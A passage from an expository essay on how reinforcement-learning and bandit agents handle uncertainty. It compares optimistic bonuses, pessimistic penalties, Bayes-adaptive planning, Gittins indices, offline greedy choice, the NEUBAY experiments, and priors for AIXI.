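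A serious objection is that such an agent may pay to avoid information. Suppose it owns a ticket that pays 1 coin if a fair coin toss matches a ball drawn from the unknown urn, with heads matching red and tails matching black. Before the toss, the chance of a match is exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, so the agent values the ticket at 0.5. After the toss, the ticket is a bet on either red or black, and the agent values either bet at 0.4. It would therefore refuse an offer of 0.45 before the toss but accept it afterwards. By every probability in its set, it would lose 0.05 on average by watching the toss. An agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence.

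Rectangular sets avoid this problem. If the adversary can pick the urn's contents separately after heads and after tails, the ticket is worth only 0.4 from the start, and its value doesn't change when the coin lands. The agent is then consistent, but its set includes worlds in which a coin toss changes the balls in an urn, so the set is harder to defend as an accurate summary of the evidence.

The axioms show only that the agent chooses as if it had such a set and such a rule. This is the same kind of "as if" that made the other descriptions interchangeable. We still have to look at how an algorithm is built to find out whether it really has an honest estimate and a separate rule.

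### When the stored figure is the biased one

UCB1 keeps its estimates separate from its optimism, because it stores the sample means and adds the bonus afterwards. Reward-biased maximum likelihood has only its fitted model, which can rate an arm at 0.7 when that arm has paid 5 coins in 10 pulls. If the model is a neural network, the bias is spread through its parameters. CQL is similar on the pessimistic side, since the penalty is part of the training and the network never produces an unpenalised estimate. We cannot say that such an agent believes one thing and accepts another, because it has only a single estimate.

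A defender of the acceptance view could reply that the figure still doesn't aim at truth, because Kumar and Becker's agent picks its model partly for the high payoff it predicts. By Velleman's standard, the figure is then at most partly a belief. The reply seems fair, but it leaves the agent with no full belief about the arm. In practice, the stored figure does everything a belief would do. It responds to evidence and guides every choice, and any other part of the system that looks up the arm's payoff will get 0.7.

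In the simplest bandits, an agent can store an inflated estimate of each arm's reward, or it can store the sample mean and add a bonus when it chooses. Both methods lead to the same choices, so the designer can decide whether the bias is in the agent's beliefs or in its rule for choosing. Only the agent that stores the sample mean can also forecast its earnings, and if the data stop coming, it can change the bonus to a penalty without relearning anything. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) builds its penalty into the values it learns. If a hospital chose treatments with CQL and quoted those values to patients as expected outcomes, the figures would reflect the penalty as well as the evidence. The hospital would need a second model, fitted without the penalty, to tell patients what to expect.

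## Would an agent with unlimited computing need these biases?

An agent with unlimited computing could calculate what to do from a calibrated forecast alone, so it would not need a separate model for choosing actions. If its prior is right and it wants the highest average reward, it would gain nothing from optimism or pessimism, whether it learns online or offline.

### Planning over what one will learn

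Suppose a gambler can play an untried machine, with a uniform prior over its payout rate, or a known machine that pays k coins per pull on average. The discount factor γ is 0.9. After w wins and b blanks on the untried machine, a calibrated gambler expects the next pull to pay with probability p = (w + 1)/(w + b + 2). The gambler can treat this record as part of the current state, like the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and apply the Bellman equation to it:

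V(w, b) = the larger of k/(1 − γ) and p × [1 + γV(w + 1, b)] + (1 − p) × γV(w, b + 1).

The first figure is the value of playing the known machine forever. The second is the value of one more pull of the untried machine, which adds either a win or a blank to the record. The equation includes the value of information, because the gambler can stay after a win and leave after a blank. Ni and colleagues trace this method, Bayes-adaptive planning, to Duff's 2002 work. It applies to any decision process, and an agent using it would order the blood test that an optimist ignores, provided the test was worth its cost.

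In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a shortcut for bandits. A machine's Gittins index is the value of k at which the gambler would be indifferent between that machine and a known one. If the machines are independent and the discount factor is constant, the best plan is always to play the machine with the highest index. To calculate it, consider every possible rule for when to stop playing the machine, and find the one with the highest ratio of

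expected discounted payouts before stopping / expected discounted number of pulls before stopping.

One rule is to stop at the first blank. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the first n pulls all pay is 1/(n + 1). The expected discounted number of pulls is 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + … = 2.56, and the expected discounted payout is 1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.81/4 + … = 1.73, so the ratio of payout to pulls is 0.68. Under the best rule, the agent keeps pulling after a blank that follows two or more wins, which raises the ratio to 0.70.

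The gambler therefore prefers the untried machine to any known machine that pays less than 0.70, while still expecting the untried one to pay half the time. The extra 0.20 comes from the freedom to leave if the machine turns out badly, though the preference looks like optimism. The gambler would still price a side bet on the next pull at 0.5.

Unlike UCB1's bonus, the index also depends on how much future rewards matter, rising from about 0.56 when γ is 0.5 to about 0.87 when γ is 0.99.

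### The best single choice from old data

An agent that must commit to one action using a fixed dataset has no later learning to plan for. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean then gives the lowest average regret.

The proof applies the earlier argument for accuracy to every possible dataset. For each dataset, no way of choosing an action can earn more on average than picking the one with the highest posterior mean, so no rule can do better on average across all datasets. Regret also depends on the reward of the truly best action, but the agent's rule doesn't affect that reward. Adding a penalty, a bonus or randomness therefore can't lower the average regret.

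Choosing the highest posterior mean does not produce an overestimate on average, unlike choosing the highest sample mean, because the posterior mean already allows for luck. Suppose two machines have independent uniform priors and the agent has seen one pull of each. The higher posterior mean is 2/3 in three cases out of four and 1/3 in the other, so it averages 0.583, which is also the chosen machine's average payout.

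This removes the main weakness of greedy choice offline. The agent's loss is the sum of three differences:

- the best action's true value minus its posterior mean;
- the best action's posterior mean minus the chosen action's posterior mean;
- the chosen action's posterior mean minus its true value.

The second term is never positive for a greedy agent, and the third averages zero if the prior is right. So the bound on the average loss depends only on how far the agent underrates the best action. With sample means, the bound also included a term for the uncertainty about the chosen action, and pessimism was the way to remove it. Aouali and colleagues derive a bound for the greedy agent of the same form as the one Jin and colleagues proved for a pessimistic agent.

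Two sets of simulations agree with the theory. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* compared greedy choice with a pessimistic rule on problems with 5 to 100 arms, and greedy choice did much better. With 50 unknown parameters, the pessimistic rule subtracted 24 posterior standard deviations from each estimate, a penalty so large that the rule was easy to beat. But the researchers also tried other penalties, and none did better than greedy choice.

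Pessimism can make an agent choose an arm that is worse on average. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of exactly 0, and each of the others has an expected reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that subtracts a little more than two standard deviations from each expected reward picks the known arm. It gives up 2 on average to avoid a 2% chance of ending up below 0.

Those simulations measured the 90th percentile of regret, so they do not directly test the theorem, which is about averages. Greedy choice isn't necessarily best on that measure, and a rule that chose at random among several arms usually did even better. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) tested the average itself, on problems with 100 or 1,000 actions, and the greedy policy again did better than the pessimistic one. The problems were drawn from the agent's own prior,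 so this result confirms the theorem but does not show how greedy choice would do on real data.

### The hundred machines again

In the hundred-machine dataset, one machine had 1,000 pulls and the other 99 had one each. With a uniform prior, a machine that paid on its only pull has a posterior mean of 0.667. The table shows what a calibrated greedy agent does given each of three possible records for the well-tested machine, assuming the other machines really pay half the time.

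| Wins in 1,000 pulls | Posterior mean | Agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.700 | Keeps the well-tested machine | Right |
| 300 | 0.300 | Switches to a machine that won once | Right |
| 600 | 0.600 | Switches to a machine that won once | Loses 0.1 coins per pull |

The agent gets the first two cases right, as before. Its mistake in the third comes from its uniform prior, which implies that some machines pay almost always and others almost never. The agent therefore treats a win as evidence of a good machine, when in fact all the machines pay at the same rate.

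The dataset cannot correct this prior. If each machine has only one pull, about half of them win whether their payout rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 or are all 0.5. A second pull of each machine would help tell these cases apart. A machine's two results should match two times in three if the rates are spread evenly, and half the time if they are all 0.5. Among 99 machines, that is about 66 matching pairs compared with about 50, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

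A pessimist would have correctly kept the machine with 600 wins. But if the payout rates were spread evenly, keeping it would cost 0.067 coins per pull. Neither rule is safe without some knowledge of how the other machines' payout rates vary.

### A Bayesian learner without penalties

Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", to test how well this approach works with neural networks and robots. It approximates a posterior by training 100 models of the environment on the same data. The models' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere.

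For each simulated episode, NEUBAY picks one model at random and keeps it throughout. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can learn to identify the kind of world it is in and adapt. Training maximises average reward over the models, with no penalty for uncertainty.

They first tried the idea on the two-armed problem described earlier, in which the data cover only one arm. The models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried arm as for the other. The trained agent tried the untried arm briefly and then settled on the better arm, as a Bayesian planner should.

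Larger problems bring back overestimation, because the learner again has to estimate values with a network. Ni and colleagues found that long simulations can control it. If the agent simulates H steps before it relies on an estimated value, the training target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × estimated value of the state reached.

Any error in the estimated value is multiplied by γ^H after H steps. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The rewards during those steps come from the simulated model, which tends to be less biased than the estimated value.

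Small mistakes in a simulated model accumulate, so most earlier methods stop a simulation after a few steps. NEUBAY stops one only when the models' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded step, and it uses layer normalisation to keep the predictions from diverging. In most tasks, at least a quarter of the simulations lasted 64 steps or more, and in some tasks at least a quarter lasted over 500.

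NEUBAY needed long simulations to perform well. On 12 datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, it averaged 80.1. When the researchers shortened the simulations by lowering the stopping threshold to a level that 1% of recorded steps exceed, the average fell to 45.1. At a level that 10% exceed, it fell to 22.5. The agents with short simulations failed because they greatly overestimated their values.

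Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. The results depended on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Conservative methods remain clearly better when the data came from a reasonably good policy that rarely strayed from its usual path. On hopper data from a partly trained policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8. In the six maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model. Adding a penalty made NEUBAY even worse in the mazes, so the problem there seems to be the models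 rather than a lack of caution.

These failures do not count against the theorem, because a hundred networks trained on the same narrow data can agree on a wrong answer, and their average is then not a calibrated belief. Ni and colleagues suggest that the posterior may be the weak point. This doesn't help practitioners much, since they don't have access to a true posterior over robot dynamics.

Two other details make the results harder to interpret. The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but gives the agent help that an offline learner would not normally have. They also trained a version without memory, which cannot adapt during an episode. It scored 75.8 on the 12 robot datasets, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better than the full version on nine similar datasets. Adapting during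 an episode was the main reason for the Bayesian approach, but it contributed little on these tasks. In the mazes that NEUBAY could solve at all, however, removing the memory lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The case for calibrated planning depends on the agent being able to finish the calculation. With ten machines and 100 rounds, there are about 3 × 10²² possible records of wins and blanks. Computing a Gittins index for each machine separately avoids most of this work. This shortcut applies only when the machines are independent, and it has no general equivalent for decision processes in which actions lead to new states.

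Practical planners therefore look only a short way ahead. Sunehag and Hutter discuss an agent that plans by simulating possible futures. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards 100,000 steps away still matter, but simulating that many steps before every move is infeasible, so the agent's designers let it look only to the end of the current game.

For an agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man, losing one may be worthwhile if it learns something useful. An agent that plans for only a single game has no reason to do that, so it always exploits what it already knows and may keep a poor policy forever. This agent's designers added random moves to make it explore.

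So optimism can replace the part of the calculation that the agent leaves out. A bonus for untried actions approximates the value of information in games that the agent doesn't simulate. The bonus takes almost no computing, but the approximation is crude. In the three-armed example, the optimist stopped pulling the informative arm.

### When the prior is bad

Unlimited computing doesn't give an agent a good prior. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI considers every computable world and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and nobody has found a language that is the natural choice.

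Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how badly this can turn out. Suppose an agent has a routine that earns 0.1 per step, which is worth 1 in total with γ = 0.9. Leaving would actually earn 1 per step, worth 10 in total, but the agent's prior gives a 95% chance that leaving leads to a place where it earns nothing forever, like the hell in the earlier example. The agent therefore values leaving at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and stays.

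The agent never finds out that it is wrong, because the routine yields the same reward in both worlds. Planning ahead does not help, since the agent expects that it could not recover from leaving the routine. This happens even though the prior gives the true world a positive probability, which is often enough for a learner that only predicts. Leike and Hutter proved that some choices of programming language give AIXI a prior of this kind, and that it will then follow almost any given policy for as long as that policy keeps earning a reasonable amount of reward.

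A less strange prior can also prevent exploration. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six squares. The agent starts on the first, where the reward is 0, and the next four each have a reward of −1. The last square gives +1 per step in one world and −1 in the other, and the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely. With γ = 0.9, walking to the end is worth 3.1 in the good world and −6.1 in the bad one, where the agent has to walk back. The average is −1.5, so the agent stays on the first square.

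Unlike the agent with the dull routine, this one may be right to stay, since staying gives the highest average return if half of all such lines are bad. A more patient agent with γ = 0.95 would value the walk at 2.6 on average and set off.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI eventually does nearly as well as possible from its current situation if its prior meets two conditions. The prior must give the true world a positive probability, and from some point on, the future value AIXI expects under that prior must be at least the best value achievable in the true world. As in Kumar and Becker's argument, the agent eventually earns about what it expects, so it earns close to the best achievable value.

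In the line example, adding a third world in which the last square pays a very high reward meets the second condition and makes the agent walk to the end. But if the designer doesn't believe in the third world, the prior is no longer calibrated, and the optimism has only moved from the decision rule into the prior. An agent with several priors can act on whichever gives the highest expected reward, so only one of them has to be optimistic enough at any given time.

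Ordinary errors in a prior may do less harm. Aouali added random errors to the means and spreads of the prior in the simulations described above. The greedy agent did worse as the errors grew, and errors in the means mattered more than errors in the spreads. It still did better than an agent with an accurate prior that ignored the connections between actions, especially when there were many actions. The test did not include a pessimistic agent, so it does not show whether a penalty would protect against a bad prior.

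### When a good average is not enough

Even with the right prior, the policy with the best average can do badly in some worlds. The gambler with γ = 0.9 tries an unknown machine instead of one known to pay 0.6. If the first pull is a blank, the unknown machine's index drops from 0.70 to 0.50 and the gambler leaves it for good. A machine that pays 0.8 starts with a blank one time in five, and the gambler then earns an average of 0.2 coins per round less than he could, forever.

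Abandoning a machine that starts with a blank is still the best plan on average, because most such machines are poor and the discount factor makes distant losses count for little. UCB1 would eventually return to the machine. A user who wants average regret per round to approach zero in every possible world therefore has a reason to prefer UCB1 even to a perfect Bayesian planner.

Something similar happens offline. Suppose a well-tested drug has cured 600 of 1,000 patients and a new one has cured its only patient. With a uniform prior, the new drug has an expected cure rate of 66.7%, so a greedy agent chooses it. But the new drug has a 36% chance of being worse than the old one, and a 9% chance of curing fewer than 30% of patients. A hospital that has promised to do no worse than before might reasonably keep the old drug.

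A user who wants such a guarantee would still want it if the agent had more computing, but the agent could then find the policy with the best guarantee exactly, instead of relying on rough confidence bounds. Wald showed that this policy is usually also the best response to a least favourable prior. The agent's forecasts can stay calibrated because its caution comes from the user's request.

### Axioms for an agent that cannot plan its whole life

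Sunehag and Hutter ask whether an optimist with limited foresight can count as rational. They start with an agent that faces bets on an unknown outcome and must accept or reject each one. They then compare two sets of axioms:

| | Strict axioms | Weaker axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Any bet | The agent is willing to accept it, reject it or do either | The agent either accepts it or rejects it |
| Two sides of a bet | The agent is willing to accept one side exactly when it is willing to reject the other | The agent can't reject both sides, but may accept both |
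| Combinations | Adding or scaling up acceptable bets gives an acceptable bet | Adding or scaling up rejected bets gives a rejected bet |
| Certain outcomes | The agent accepts a certain gain | The agent rejects a certain loss |

An agent that obeys the strict axioms must act as if it had a single probability for each outcome and accepted bets with a positive expected value. If it chooses whole policies this way, it is a Bayesian planner. An agent that obeys the weaker axioms acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted a bet if any of them gave it a positive expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms led to a similar set, but their agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set instead of its highest.

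Betting on both outcomes of an event can be costly. Suppose the set puts the chance of heads between 40% and 60%. The agent accepts a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails, because it would gain 0.12 on average if heads had a 60% chance. It also accepts a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1.2 on heads, because it would gain the same amount if tails had a 60% chance. If it holds both bets on the same toss, it loses 0.2 however the coin lands.

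Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent takes one bet at a time, so nobody can combine the two against it. They also consider cases where the agent sees the outcome only if it accepts the bet, so even a losing bet gives it information. The first reply seems only partly right, because someone could offer the two bets on alternate tosses, and with a fair coin the agent would lose 0.1 per toss on average. The losses would stop if the agent narrowed its set as it saw more tosses, because it would refuse both bets once it put the chance of heads between 49% and 51%.

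They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can choose a policy for its entire life at once. Such an agent makes only one decision, which already includes the value of everything it will learn. The weaker axioms are for an agent that has to decide step by step because it can't plan that far ahead.

On this basis, they defend choosing an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. If every value in each range is equally likely, the strict axioms forbid this choice for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because the first option's average is lower. The weaker axioms allow it because the first option might be the better one, but they still rule out an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, which an algorithm that explores purely to reduce uncertainty might try.

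An agent that could plan its whole lifetime would try the uncertain option only if enough rounds remained to make the attempt worthwhile. It would need about 10 rounds if the safer option returns 0.7, about 30 if it returns 0.75, and about 140 if it returns 0.8. The optimist always tries the uncertain option, even with one round left, so it matches this planner only when enough rounds remain. An agent that maximises only its next reward never tries the uncertain option, however long its lifetime.
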